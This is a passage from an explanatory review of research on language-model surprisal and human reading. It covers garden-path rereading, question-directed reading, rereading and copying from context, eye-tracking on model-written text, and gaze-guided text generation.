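This would make the word about 17 billion times less probable in the ambiguous version. The model with the steepest slope never gave any word in the test sentences a surprisal above 25 bits. Even a jump from complete certainty to 25 bits would add only 310 ms. These assumptions favour surprisal theory, since the average effect was 584 ms and would take 47 bits. (Elsewhere the article puts the lower end of the range at 441 ms, which raises the 34 bits to 36.)

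The calculation assumes that reading time rises linearly with surprisal. If it rose more steeply at high surprisal, very surprising words could take much longer to read than 12.4 ms per bit implies. Timkey and colleagues therefore compared words of similar surprisal from the two kinds of sentence. They divided the critical words of garden-path sentences into four groups by GPT-2 surprisal and matched each group with ordinary words in the same range, at similar positions in the sentence. They measured go-past time at the following word because look-backs often start one word late.

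For words with surprisal between 12 and 15 bits, go-past time after a look-back averaged 802 ms in ordinary sentences and 1,840 ms in garden-path sentences. A function of surprisal alone, whatever its shape, predicts the same reading time for words with the same surprisal, so its predictions will be too low for the garden-path sentences or too high for the ordinary ones. Differences in word length and frequency did not explain the result.

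The comparison rules out any increasing function of GPT-2's surprisal, and the other model families gave similar results. It doesn't rule out a function of the readers' own surprisal. Two words may each have a surprisal of 13 bits under GPT-2 even though people expect one far less than the other.

### Retraining a model on reading times

*An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* examines this possibility. Ryo Yoshida and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 so that its surprisal would match the self-paced reading times of garden-path sentences, then tested it on sentences with different verbs and critical words. On the word after the critical one, the smallest GPT-2 accounted for 7%, 19% and 15% of the slowdown in the three types of sentence before fine-tuning, and 73%, 83% and 73% afterwards.

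The model learned more than the pattern of each sentence type. After fine-tuning only on sentences like "The girl fed the lamb remained relatively calm", in which the girl is the one being fed, it predicted a 51 ms slowdown for a different type, compared with 10 ms before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also improved its predictions of reading times for ordinary stories. However, it became worse at predicting text, and its average surprisal in Natural Stories rose from about 5.7 to 6.3 bits per token.

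Yoshida and colleagues also trained models on the harder type of relative clause, which is usually thought to be hard because readers must remember a distant noun. The best model captured only 22% of the slowdown at the verb, and predictions for ordinary text mostly got worse. They take this as a sign that the method can't imitate every kind of difficulty, though they leave open whether more data would change the result.

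Garden-path slowdowns can therefore be consistent with some set of word probabilities. But people in a self-paced experiment can't look back, so all their difficulty shows up in the time between key presses. The fine-tuned model has not had to predict forward reading and rereading separately, and a single surprisal value would be unlikely to predict both well. GPT-2 predicted at most 29 ms of the 313 ms slowdown in go-past time, so its surprisal difference would have to be at least ten times as large to predict the full slowdown. That would also raise its predicted slowdown in forward reading time from 12 ms to at least 120 ms, while readers slowed by only 17 ms.

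A defender of surprisal could answer that some readers may still have the correct interpretation in mind when they reach "was" and read on with little delay, while others may have discarded it, so they find the word almost impossible and look back.

### Too many open interpretations

Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, tested a version of this idea. A language model's probability for the next word may in effect average over many grammatical analyses of the sentence. If a reader can keep only a few, they may have dropped the correct one by the time they need it, and will then find the critical word much more surprising.

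An example with invented probabilities shows how this works. Suppose that after "The hiker found the dog", the correct analysis has a probability of 0.05 and makes "was" fairly likely, at 0.1. The wrong analysis has a probability of 0.95 and gives "was" only 0.0001. Together they give

$$0.05 \times 0.1 + 0.95 \times 0.0001 \approx 0.0051$$

which is 7.6 bits. A reader who has dropped the correct analysis is left with 0.0001, or 13.3 bits. In the version with "that", the surprisal is 3.3 bits. Losing the correct analysis therefore raises the difference between the two versions from 4.3 bits to 10.

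The researchers used models that write out their grammatical analyses, and varied how many the models could keep, from 1 to 1,000. They also forced the models to misinterpret sentences by calculating surprisal only from the analyses, out of 1,000, that had the wrong interpretation. They compared the predictions with self-paced reading times from about 2,000 people.

Keeping fewer analyses increased the predicted garden-path effect, which was largest when the model kept roughly two to ten. When it kept only one, its analyses were so poor that the critical word was surprising in both versions of the sentence, and the difference between them shrank. But every predicted effect was far too small, even from the models forced into the wrong interpretation. Those models still gave too much probability to a word that their analysis made ungrammatical.

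Even the 10 bits in the invented example would explain little of the slowdown. An earlier study used the same self-paced reading data and estimated a slope of about 2 ms per bit, so 10 bits would add about 20 ms. In sentences like the one about the girl and the lamb, people took over 300 ms longer across the critical word and the two after it. Limiting the number of analyses a model keeps also fails for ordinary sentences, where surprisal predicted reading times better when the models kept more analyses.

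The researchers think surprisal might still help explain look-backs. Readers could notice from a sudden rise in surprisal that something has gone wrong, and a separate repair process would then take most of the time. Accepting this explanation would mean giving up the claim that surprisal determines all of the difficulty.

### Where readers look back to

A word's surprisal might help predict when a reader looks back, but it doesn't indicate where they will look. Some researchers think the location matters little, because looking back just gives the reader time to think without taking in new words. Others think readers return to the place where they misinterpreted the text.

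In a 2025 preprint of the eye-tracking study, Timkey and colleagues counted the fixations on three earlier words after a look-back. In the hiker sentence, these would be "hiker", "found" and the word just before the one where the look-back started. The last of these received the most fixations overall, as one would expect if people looked back only to give themselves more time. But the ambiguity increased fixations proportionally more on "found", the verb whose meaning the reader has to revise. Rereading was therefore partly selective, but it may not have improved understanding. Timkey and colleagues mention other research suggesting that people reread to confirm their first, incorrect interpretation.

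The findings are different for ordinary text. In *An information-theoretic analysis of targeted regressions during reading*, Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) compared two reasons readers may look back: to return to a word that supports the current one, or to a word that the current one has made doubtful. The researchers distinguished these cases with pointwise mutual information, the measure applied earlier to "Elvis" and "Presley", but took the rest of the sentence into account.

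The value is positive when the later word makes the earlier one more probable, as "portrait" does for "artist", and negative when it makes the earlier one less probable. Wilcox and colleagues estimated these values with BERT, a language model that fills in missing words using the text on both sides. They then predicted the number of look-backs between every pair of words in a sentence, allowing for distance, length, frequency and surprisal.

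In three English collections and six other languages, people looked back more often between words with a positive association. Negative association values did not consistently improve predictions of look-backs. Look-backs were also more likely to start at rare words and land on surprising ones. In English, distance had by far the strongest effect, and most look-backs went to nearby words.

The predictions improved further when Wilcox and colleagues replaced the actual earlier word with an average over the words that could have appeared there. Readers may have skipped or half forgotten the word, and may look back to confirm what they think it was. So a reader who glances from "Tupelo" back to "born" may be confirming a connection without doubting the statement. But the analysis left out words that BERT splits into several tokens, which probably excluded many unfamiliar names.

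### Looking back to a possible misprint

Doubt about an earlier word may be too rare in newspapers and stories to show up in such averages. In *Readers make targeted regressions to plausible errors in reanalysis*, Clark, Levy and Gibson (2026) created it deliberately, with sentences such as "The boy licked the big round ball into the net". This is grammatical but unlikely to be what the writer meant, and changing one letter, so that "licked" becomes "kicked", repairs it. In the plausible version, the boy licks "the big round lollipop with delight".

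The two versions are identical up to "ball" or "lollipop", so the surprisal of "licked" is the same in both. Surprisal may show that something is odd at "ball", but it can't explain why a reader would go back to "licked" in particular. Clark and colleagues used a model that also estimates which earlier words are errors. Following Bayes' rule, it weighs how probable a possible intended sentence is against how easily that sentence could have turned into the printed one:

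$$p(\text{intended} \mid \text{printed}) \propto p(\text{intended}) \times p(\text{printed} \mid \text{intended})$$

"Kicked" is a plausible alternative to "licked" because boys often kick balls into nets and the two words differ by only one letter. When the model reaches "ball", it therefore assigns a lower probability to the verb having been "licked".

Two hundred people read such sentences as blurred text, moving a mouse to bring a small area into focus. The mouse position stood in for where their eyes were. The table shows how much each kind of error raised the odds of going back to the verb, compared with the plausible sentences and beyond any change in the odds for the words in the middle. The percentages come from the published statistical coefficients.

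| Kind of error | Example | Increase in the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Similar word | The boy licked the big round ball into the net | 45% |
| Unrelated word | The boy read the big round ball into the net | 32% |
| No easy correction | The boy kicked the big round breath after the run | about 0 |
| Misspelling | The boy kjcked the big round ball into the net | about 0 |

Readers looked back at the verb when changing it would repair the sentence. The model also predicts that readers will look back more often at a similar word than at an unrelated one. The estimates differed in the predicted direction, but their uncertainty ranges overlap considerably. Misspellings held readers' attention the first time, so readers had less reason to return to them.

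"Licked" and "ball" are more weakly associated than "licked" and "lollipop", yet they produced more look-backs, the opposite of the pattern in ordinary text. The two findings are compatible if people usually look back to confirm their reading and only occasionally to correct it. But the task may have encouraged correction, because participants had to say after every sentence whether they had noticed an error.

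Readers hardly slowed down at "ball". They were more likely to go back instead, which suggests that people readily reread when they can. *Revising with a Backward Glance* (2023) considers human look-backs as a signal for when a language-processing program should revise an earlier decision.

### Surprisal that follows the eyes

Surprisal is usually calculated as if the reader had seen every earlier word once, in order, and remembered all of them. Real readers skip many words, go back to others and forget. In *Towards A Scanpath-Conditioned Surprisal Theory*, Mooney and Ho (2026) calculate surprisal at each fixation by treating each earlier word as available only with some probability, which depends on the path the particular reader's eyes have taken and on how memory fades. In their tests on eye-tracking data, this version predicted reading durations better than standard surprisal.

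The idea could be useful for studying facts. Suppose the reader who knows where Elvis Presley was born, for whom "Tupelo" had an invented surprisal of 1 bit, skips his name and doesn't realise whom the sentence is about. "Tupelo" may then be as improbable as it is for someone who never learned the fact, at 11 bits. The town makes sense once the reader looks back at "Presley", but standard surprisal is the same before and after.

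This method takes the path of the eyes as given, so it helps to explain how long people look at a word but not why they go back to it. Timkey and colleagues also included two models with imperfect memory, but these underestimated rereading in garden-path sentences about as badly as the others.

### From grammar to facts

The garden-path sentences are about unnamed hikers, suspects and bus drivers, so no reader could know beforehand whether what they state is true. They are hard to read because readers must abandon one sentence structure for another. "Elvis Presley was born in the city of Memphis" is false, but readers don't have to revise its structure. The experiments therefore don't show that a false or unfamiliar fact doubles the rate of look-backs, or that surprisal underestimates the resulting rereading by a factor of ten.

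Surprisal's success in predicting forward reading may not extend to facts either. In the Leiden experiments, false statements caused more look-backs, but they also lengthened the first pass by far more than surprisal is likely to explain. Surprisal also has some use in predicting rereading. For the Potsdam students, matching the language model to the reader's subject improved predictions of go-past time much more than of first-pass time.

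The misprint experiment is closer to reading factual content, because readers need some knowledge of the world to find "licked the ball into the net" odd. But everyone shares this knowledge, and the sentence has an obvious correction. A reader who sees "Memphis" and remembers "Tupelo" has already found the wrong word and may have no reason to look back. Someone who is less sure might return to "born" to check that the sentence doesn't say "lived".

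A look-back from a name is weak evidence that the reader doubts the fact, because the reader may instead be confirming a connection, recovering a skipped word or checking for a misprint. The model's surprisal for the name does not distinguish these reasons. Knowing where the eyes landed and whether the reader knew the fact would help tell them apart.

Researchers could apply the method of Timkey and colleagues to facts, using pairs of sentences that differ only in a name, such as "Tupelo" and "Memphis", and the questionnaire that Oh and Linzen propose. If surprisal predicted informed readers' forward reading but not their look-backs, the split found for grammar would extend to facts.

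## Reading to find an answer, and reading the same text twice

Readers may also return to a name because they need it to answer a question, as in the earlier example of someone who has just been asked where Elvis Presley was born. For *OneStop*, the eye-movement dataset behind the milliseconds-per-bit figures above, Berzak and colleagues gave half of the readers a question before each paragraph. They also had everyone read two articles twice, so the recordings show how people read facts they have just read once before.

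### A question before each paragraph

Each of the 360 participants read ten of 30 articles from the *Guardian*, one paragraph at a time. After each paragraph, they answered a multiple-choice question and could not go back to reread the paragraph. Half of the participants also saw the question, but not the possible answers, before the paragraph. For every question, the researchers had marked the answer passage, the part of the paragraph that contains the information needed to answer it. These passages averaged 32 words and usually did not give the correct answer word for word.

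Seeing the question first made people faster and more accurate. Those who saw it first spent 23.1 minutes on the articles and answered 86.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 28.9 minutes and 81.2% for the other group. Reading the questions in advance took 3.5 minutes, so they still saved time overall.

*Eye Movements in Information-Seeking Reading* (Shubi and Berzak, 2023) examined where readers saved time, using data from the 269 participants recorded by then. The table compares the two groups in each part of the paragraph. The look-back figures are approximate because they are sums of rounded values.

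| Part of the paragraph | Change in total time per word with the question first | Look-backs per fixated word, ordinary reading | Look-backs per fixated word, question first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer passage | 60 ms less | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Answer passage | no reliable change | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| After the answer passage | 48 ms less | 0.35 | 0.33 |

People who knew the question spent about as much time on the answer passage as ordinary readers did, and skimmed the rest. It is important to compare the groups on the same words because people usually speed up as they move through a paragraph, which makes early passages look more important than late ones.

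People who had the question in mind moved back and forth within the answer passage more often than ordinary readers and were more likely to return to it after leaving. Their first-pass times were moderately shorter than those of ordinary readers throughout the paragraph, including in the answer passage, and did not differ between parts of the paragraph. Relevance to the question therefore mainly affected rereading. *Human Attention during Goal-directed Reading Comprehension Relies on Task Optimization*, a separate eye-tracking study from 2021, also found that basic features of the text influenced the first pass and relevance to the question influenced rereading.

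Shubi and Berzak describe three stages in which readers look for the relevant passage, work on it, and then finish the paragraph quickly. The pattern was much weaker when people chose an answer with no support in that passage. These people may have missed the passage or read inattentively throughout.

### Surprisal when readers have a question

Gruteke Klein and colleagues used the same recordings to test whether surprisal predicts reading times as well for these readers. They compared 30 language models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and used the smallest, a Pythia model, for their main analysis because it fitted the reading times best.

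Their main result was that reading time still rises roughly in line with surprisal, but surprisal predicts it less well. A flexible curve fitted first-pass times slightly better than a straight line, but the relationship was close to linear both inside and outside the answer passage, with a shallower slope than in ordinary reading. Shubi and Berzak's analysis of total time suggests that this is because surprisal had a weaker effect in the parts people skimmed. Inside the answer passage, it slowed them about as much as in ordinary reading.

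The model's context in this analysis contained only the paragraph, although the readers also had a question in mind. If surprisal theory is right, adding the question should bring the model's probabilities closer to the readers' own and improve the predictions. Gruteke Klein and colleagues found no significant improvement when they added the question (p = 0.25). Adding instructions like those the participants received did not help either, and much larger models gave similar results.

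This comparison used first-pass times, which may have made an improvement hard to find. If a question mainly affects rereading, even a model that represented the reader's task perfectly might predict first-pass times only slightly better. Total reading time would be a more sensitive test, but there is reason to doubt that surprisal would show an improvement there.

### Relevant words can be predictable

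A reader who wants to know which day a festival ends might read this invented sentence: "The festival runs from Friday to Sunday with support from Kestrel Insurance." If a model gives "Sunday" a probability of 0.8 (0.3 bits of surprisal) and "Kestrel" a probability of 1 in 4,096 (12 bits), then at 6.7 ms of total time per bit, the *OneStop* figure for ordinary reading, surprisal adds 2 ms at "Sunday" and 80 ms at "Kestrel", even though this reader needs "Sunday" and can skip the sponsor.

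Putting the question in the model's context doesn't solve this problem. A question about the last day would, if anything, make "Sunday" more probable, which shortens the predicted reading time for the word the reader is looking for. A word's surprisal depends on how well the context predicts it and doesn't determine its relevance, which depends on what the reader will do with the information.

The closest real case is Hahn and Keller's 2023 eye-tracking study, which used news articles with questions whose answer was a name. According to Shubi and Berzak's account, people spent longer on that name if they had seen the question beforehand. The name and the text before it were the same in both conditions, so surprisal computed from the article could not have predicted the difference.

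The task can also change how much a word's frequency or predictability affects reading. Shubi and Berzak cite an experiment in which people searched a text for a particular word, and the frequency of the other words no longer affected their reading. In another, people proofread for real words used by mistake, such as "trial" for "trail", and predictability affected them more than in ordinary reading. Someone checking an article for factual errors may read more like the proofreaders. In the Leiden experiments, preparing for a memory test made little difference to the effect of false statements, but any fact could be useful for a memory test, while only a few help answer a particular question.

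Gruteke Klein and colleagues consider two broad explanations for why the question did not improve predictions. Current language models may represent a reader's task poorly, in which case better models could help. Or some influences on reading time may not operate through surprisal at all, which would be a problem for Levy's causal bottleneck. A defender of surprisal theory could reply that the theory is about difficulty, and that people skim a passage because they don't need it, not because it is easy. This defence seems reasonable, but if we accept it, a short reading time is no longer good evidence that the reader expected the words.

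### Attention as a limited resource

Hahn and Keller explain both kinds of influence with a computational model called NEAT (Neural Attention Tradeoff). Its starting point is that looking at words costs effort, so a good reader looks only at those that help enough with the task. An early version, described in *Modeling Human Reading with Neural Attention* (2016), moves through a text and decides at each word whether to fixate it or skip it. One of the inputs to this decision is the probability that the model had predicted for the word. Training adjusts the decisions to keep a combined cost low:

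$$\text{cost} = \text{error on the task} + \alpha \times \text{number of words fixated}$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets the penalty for looking at a word. In the 2016 version, the task was to retain the text as a whole, and the trained model predicted well which words people skipped in the Dundee newspaper corpus. Hahn and Keller later changed the task to answering a question, and the model also accounted for the differences between people who had seen the question in advance and people who had not.

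On this account, surprisal matters in ordinary reading because readers can't guess an improbable word, so they lose information if they skip it. They therefore need to look at "Kestrel" but may not need to look at "Sunday". A reader answering a question about dates can safely skip "Kestrel" but risks a wrong answer by skipping "Sunday", even though they could probably have guessed it.

In NEAT, surprisal is therefore one way a text affects eye movements, but not the only one. Shubi and Berzak point out that NEAT predicts how long people look at each word but not the order of their fixations, so it doesn't explain why readers in *OneStop* returned to the answer passage.

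### The second reading

After their ten articles, the *OneStop* participants read two of them again, with a different question for each paragraph. One was the article they had just finished, and the other came from earlier in the session, with two to ten articles in between.

Meiri and Berzak (2024), in *Déjà Vu*, found that people read a text much faster the second time and skipped more words. Their comprehension also improved slightly, with correct answers rising from 81.2% to 84.1% in ordinary reading and from 86.9% to 90.5% among those who saw the questions first. Surprisal, computed as if the text were new, affected total reading time less than it had in the first reading, even after the researchers allowed for the faster pace. It still had some effect, so people had not simply memorised the words.

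In ordinary reading, people reread an article a little more slowly when they had read other articles in between than when they reread it immediately, and surprisal affected them somewhat more. They had apparently forgotten some of the text, although the exact number of articles in between had no detectable effect.

The time people saved on the second reading also depended on what they had been looking for in the first. Those who saw the questions before reading saved more time outside the answer passage than inside it. They saved more time inside the answer passage when the old and new questions shared it than when the answers were in different places. Two people who have read a fact equally often may therefore differ in how easily they reread it, because only one of them needed it the first time.

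### Copying from the context

To imitate the second reading, Gruteke Klein and colleagues put the whole paragraph in the model's context and then computed surprisal for the same paragraph again. Surprisal fell almost to zero and lost practically all its power to predict first-pass times. The result was the same with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and with the small Pythia model when the context also included the other paragraphs people had read between the two presentations.

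The language models in these experiments are transformers, which keep a separate internal representation of every token in their context. Components called attention heads retrieve information from these representations. Some of them, known as induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it. At the second "born in the city of", they find the first one and make "Tupelo" almost certain. The model doesn't need to have learned Presley's birthplace in training, because the answer is in the context.

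Earlier words don't fade in this process as they do in people's memories. A model can copy a name from hundreds of tokens back, as long as the text fits in the context. In an experiment by Vaidya, Turek and Huth, which Gruteke Klein and colleagues cite, people guessed the next word of a text they had already read. They were right much less often than language models were, and induction heads accounted for much of the models' advantage.

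People probably remember the gist of a paragraph better than its wording. In the earlier example, "Tupelo" had a probability of 0.0005 (an invented figure), or a surprisal of 11 bits, for a reader who did not know Presley's birthplace. On the second reading, this reader may remember only that it was a small city in Mississippi. If that raises the probability to 1/16, the surprisal falls to 4 bits. A model that copies the name from the first reading with a probability of 0.99 has a surprisal of 0.01 bits, while the same model without the first reading in its context may still have a surprisal of 11 bits. The reader's surprisal is between these two values because the reader remembers only part of the text.

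A method that lets earlier words fade, such as Mooney and Ho's version of surprisal, might come closer. But it would need to separate memory for the wording from memory for the fact, since a reader can forget the sentence about Tupelo and still remember where Presley was born.

### Repeated mentions within an article

Names recur even in a text that people read only once, and a model can copy them each time. Several studies have found that surprisal fits reading times better when the model's context is cut short, as we would expect if perfect memory were always a disadvantage.

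Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference*, computed GPT-2 surprisal with 28 context lengths, from 1 to 1,023 tokens, and compared it with reading times from four English collections, including *OneStop*. Among very short contexts, the fit was often best at about 2 to 4 tokens and then got worse. It improved again beyond about 20 tokens, and in the collections with longer texts it was best at roughly 500 to 1,000. Readers seem to depend on both the last few words and what they remember of the whole text.

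The benefit varied by word class. Increasing the context from 2 tokens to the maximum lowered surprisal more for names than for any other class, but it did not reliably improve the fit for names because the results varied widely between collections. The fit did improve reliably for common nouns, verbs and numerals. Among fact-bearing words, then, a long context clearly helped with numbers, while the earlier text may help the model predict names more than it helps readers.

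To find out what makes long contexts useful, Kajikawa and colleagues replaced people and things mentioned more than once with pronouns in the model's context, so that "the tall buffalo hunter" became "he". They changed only the context and still computed surprisal for the original words. With the longest context, surprisal's contribution to the fit fell by between 16.5% and 42.4%, depending on the collection and the reading measure. Replacing people and things mentioned only once changed about as many tokens but usually reduced the contribution less. The exception was Provo, whose passages are very short.

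Kajikawa and colleagues conclude that tracking people and things through a text is one reason why long contexts help to predict reading times. But replacing "Presley" with "he" removes both the information about who the text is about and the earlier "Presley" that the model could copy. Using a description such as "the singer from Mississippi" instead would separate the two, because it would identify the same person without repeating the name. If the fit to reading times then stayed high, identifying the person would be enough to produce it. If the fit fell as far as it does with pronouns, the repeated name would be the more likely cause.

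## People reading text written by a language model

People wrote almost all the texts in the experiments described so far, and researchers calculated surprisal afterwards with a language model. When a model writes the text, its next-token probabilities determine which words the reader sees. If the model is uncertain about a singer's birthplace, that uncertainty should be visible in the probabilities, and researchers can check whether readers slow down at the word that names the place.

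In *EMTeC*, Bolliger, Haller and colleagues (2024) recorded and published the eye movements of 107 native English speakers reading texts by three language models, Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters), Mistral 7B Instruct (7 billion) and WizardLM (13 billion). Each person read 42 texts, averaging 87 words, without knowing that a machine had written them. The researchers started with 106 prompts and dropped any for which a model repeated the question, called itself an AI or wrote in the first person.

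They also saved internal values while the models generated the text. The transition scores rate every token in the vocabulary at each step and convert directly into probabilities. The attention scores indicate how heavily the model drew on each earlier token, and the hidden states are lists of numbers that represent each token in each layer. The only earlier collection of eye movements on machine-written text they found used a Google translation of an Agatha Christie novel and did not include these values.

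### Five ways to choose the next word

The word a model writes depends on both its probabilities and its decoding strategy, the rule for choosing a token. Suppose that after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a model gives "Tupelo" a probability of 0.5, "Memphis" 0.3 and "Jackson" 0.15, and divides the remaining 0.05 among other towns. The table treats each name as a single token and shows what the five strategies in EMTeC would do with these invented numbers.

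| Strategy | Rule | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | Take the most probable token | Always "Tupelo" |
| Beam search | Extend several probable sequences in parallel (four in EMTeC) and keep the most probable one | "Tupelo", unless another name leads to a more probable text |
| Ancestral sampling | Draw at random from all tokens, according to their probabilities | "Memphis" 30% of the time |
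| Top-k sampling | Draw only from the k most probable tokens (50 in EMTeC) | With k = 2, "Memphis" 37.5% of the time |
| Top-p sampling | Draw only from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities exceed p in total (0.9 in EMTeC) | "Memphis" about 32% of the time, and never a town outside the first three |

For the three sampling strategies, Bolliger and colleagues also set a temperature of 0.8, which makes probable tokens somewhat more probable. The table omits the temperature.

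Sampling can produce a false name even when the model assigns the true one a higher probability. Greedy search avoids this, but it produces a false name every time the most probable name is false.

The decoding strategies made little difference to the texts or to how people read them. Average surprisal, calculated with GPT-2, was about 5% higher for ancestral sampling than for greedy search. First-pass time on the words people fixated averaged between 265 and 268 ms for all five strategies, and total time ranged from 323 ms for greedy search to 331 ms for beam search.

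### Surprisal, entropy and the writer's own probabilities

Bolliger, Haller and Jäger (2024), in *On the alignment of LM language generation and human language comprehension*, tested how well surprisal and entropy predict these reading times. Each measure improved predictions of first-pass time with all five models tested. Values from GPT-2, the smallest model, gave the best predictions, and those from WizardLM, the largest, gave the worst. Large models also predict reading times less well for human writing. Combining surprisal and entropy usually worked better than using either alone.

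Their entropy is the sum of the values for all the tokens in a word, unlike the next-token entropy that Wilcox and colleagues used. The sum approximates uncertainty about the whole word, but it partly depends on which word appeared. A name that splits into four tokens contributes four values, and a reader could not have anticipated the last three before seeing how the name began.

The researchers then used surprisal and entropy from GPT-2 to analyse each of the 14 combinations of model and decoding strategy separately (beam search was unavailable for Phi-2). Both measures usually helped predict how long people read, but not whether they looked back from a word on the first pass. No strategy consistently produced the best fit. In Phi-2's top-k texts, for example, surprisal predicted first-pass time relatively well but the other reading measures relatively badly. The clearest pattern was that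 entropy best predicted rereading and total time in top-p texts, with one exception among the three models.

With 14 combinations, six reading measures and two predictors, there are 168 comparisons, and each person read only three texts from each combination. Some of the differences between strategies are probably due to chance.

The last experiment used the transition scores. The baseline contained surprisal from the model that wrote the text, calculated afterwards from the prompt and the finished text. The researchers then replaced it with the surprisal recorded during writing. This improved predictions of first-pass time only for the texts WizardLM wrote with greedy or beam search. For the other texts, it made no significant difference or made the predictions slightly worse. Replacing recalculated entropy with recorded entropy did not significantly improve the predictions.

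I think Bolliger and colleagues go too far in concluding that we can't infer how hard people will find a text from the model's uncertainty while writing it. For most texts, the surprisal recorded during writing did not predict first-pass time significantly worse than recalculated surprisal. Recalculated surprisal from these models helped to predict reading times in the collection as a whole, so recorded surprisal probably does too. The experiment does show that saving the original values gives researchers little advantage over recalculating them.

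Readers' expectations may still be less definite than a model's. Bolliger and colleagues cite a study by Liu and others in which surprisal fitted reading times better after the researchers flattened the model's probabilities with a temperature of about 2.5. The temperature of 0.8 in EMTeC sharpens the probabilities instead.

### Factual texts in EMTeC

The table shows averages for each of the six types of text requested in the prompts. The reading times include only words that people fixated, and the surprisal values come from GPT-2.

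| Type of text | Prompts | Surprisal | First-pass time | Total time | Words reread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments and descriptions | 11 | 3.7 | 263 ms | 310 ms | 19% |
| Stories and dialogues | 6 | 3.6 | 239 ms | 273 ms | 17% |
| Poems | 4 | 5.7 | 296 ms | 404 ms | 33% |
| Summaries of a given text | 8 | 4.5 | 270 ms | 342 ms | 26% |
| News articles based on a synopsis | 7 | 4.1 | 274 ms | 342 ms | 24% |
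| Texts based on five key words | 6 | 3.6 | 275 ms | 338 ms | 22% |

The summaries and news articles are the most clearly factual texts. People read them more slowly than the stories, but that is weak evidence that factual content slows reading. The key-word texts had the same average surprisal as the stories and also took much longer to read. Their words were longer, at 5.4 characters compared with 4.6, and less common.

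Bolliger and colleagues point out that a model could invent something in response to the last three kinds of prompt, which partly fix what the text should contain. Their annotations cover grammar, word properties and readability, but not whether a statement is true or supported by the prompt. Neither paper analyses factual passages separately, nor does any other study found so far.

The readers would also have had trouble noticing invented details. They saw only a sentence introducing the topic, never the source text, so they could recognise a false detail only if they already knew the facts or the summary contradicted itself. The comprehension questions don't measure what readers already knew, because the researchers corrected any question that asked about general knowledge.

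The collection includes 210 summaries and news articles, with 14 versions for each prompt. If some versions contain an unsupported name and others don't, researchers could still mark those names and compare the stored probabilities with the reading times. Only about eight people read each version, so researchers would need to combine data from many such names.

### The same news in a model's words

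Surprisal depends on wording as well as on facts. In *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing*, Cekini, Biondi and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Terra to rewrite 500 news articles, keeping the same facts and quoted statements and adding or omitting nothing of substance. It refused four, which left 496 pairs of originals and rewrites.

Average surprisal per token was 6.5% lower in the rewrites, which by itself would predict faster reading. But the predicted reading time per word rose by 1.6%, from 230 to 233 ms. The model had used words that were less common and about 6% longer. The rewrites were slightly shorter, so the predicted time for a whole article fell by about 1%.

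Part of the drop in surprisal may come from the longer words, which tend to contain more tokens that are easy to predict from the start of the word, like "elo" after "Tup". These tokens lower the average surprisal per token even if the whole words are no easier to predict.

The reading times for these articles are predictions rather than measurements. They come from a program that Cekini and colleagues trained on eye movements recorded while people read human writing. Its average error for a text was 15 ms per word, more than four times the difference it predicted here. Averaging over 496 pairs removes much of the random error, but it wouldn't correct a consistent error in the program's predictions for model-written prose. The researchers could have tested for that with EMTeC.

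### Gaze-guided text generation

Predicted reading times can also influence what a model writes. Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation*, combined a language model with a gaze model, a second program that predicts first-pass times. The text grows in four steps, which repeat for each token:

1. The language model gives each possible next token a probability. Adding the logarithms of the probabilities of all the tokens so far gives each candidate text a token score.
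2. For the eight candidates with the highest token scores, the gaze model predicts the first-pass time of every word, and the sum is the gaze score.
3. The program multiplies the gaze score by a number that the user has set, the gaze weight, and adds the result to the token score.
4. Beam search continues from the candidates with the highest totals.

If $g_i$ is the predicted first-pass time for token $i$, measured in standard deviations from the average, and $\lambda$ is the gaze weight, the total for a text of $t$ tokens is

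$$\text{total score} = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log p(w_i \mid w_{<i}) + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{t} g_i$$

A negative weight makes words that people read quickly more likely to be chosen, and a positive weight does the same for words that slow readers down. A weight of 0 leaves the language model's output unchanged.

The formula has no term for accuracy. For example, suppose "Tupelo" and "Memphis" have the same probabilities as in the earlier example, and the gaze model predicts a shorter time for "Memphis" because it is the more familiar name. The gaze scores are also invented, and the logarithms are natural.

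| Name | Token score | Gaze score | Total with weight 0 | Total with weight −2 | Total with weight +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tupelo | −0.7 | 0.4 | −0.7 | −1.5 | 0.1 |
| Memphis | −1.2 | −0.1 | −1.2 | −1.0 | −1.4 |

Without the gaze model, the language model chooses "Tupelo". With a gaze-model weight of −2, which is supposed to make the text easier, it chooses the false name. Whether this happens in practice is unknown, because Säuberli and colleagues tested only short stories, which they chose partly so that readers' knowledge of a topic would matter less. Methods that steer a model towards accurate statements need a signal other than the gaze model's predictions.

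For the test, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 wrote stories from six prompts, with gaze weights of −2, 0 and +2. The gaze model was a small GPT-2 fine-tuned on EMTeC. On texts held back from training, it explained 35.5% of the variation in first-pass times, only slightly more than the 31.4% for word length and frequency alone. Weights beyond ±3 often made the stories repetitive.

Twelve native and twelve non-native speakers of English each read six of the 18 stories. In both groups, first-pass reading times were significantly shorter with the negative gaze weight and longer with the positive one (p < 0.001 in each case). The effect was stronger for the non-native speakers, and making stories harder worked better than making them easier. Readers rated the stories as more difficult as the gaze weight rose, but their interest hardly changed. The results are probably less certain than the p-values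 imply, because there were only six stories at each weight and the analysis allowed for differences between readers but not between stories.

Most of the effect came from vocabulary. Once the researchers controlled for word length and how many native speakers know each word, the gaze weight made no further difference for native readers. For non-native readers, only the harder stories still took longer than expected. Säuberli and colleagues' gaze model was much worse at predicting go-past time, so their method can't easily account for rereading, which false statements also increased in the Leiden experiments.

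### Which chatbot answers people prefer

Developers train chatbots partly on people's choices between two answers, and some researchers hope that eye movements could add to this feedback. In *OASST-ETC DATASET*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked the eye movements of 24 people as they read and compared pairs of answers to the same question. People spent more time and made more fixations per word on the rejected answers, but the differences were only about a fifth of a standard deviation. The differences were similar for the pairs on which all the readers agreed.

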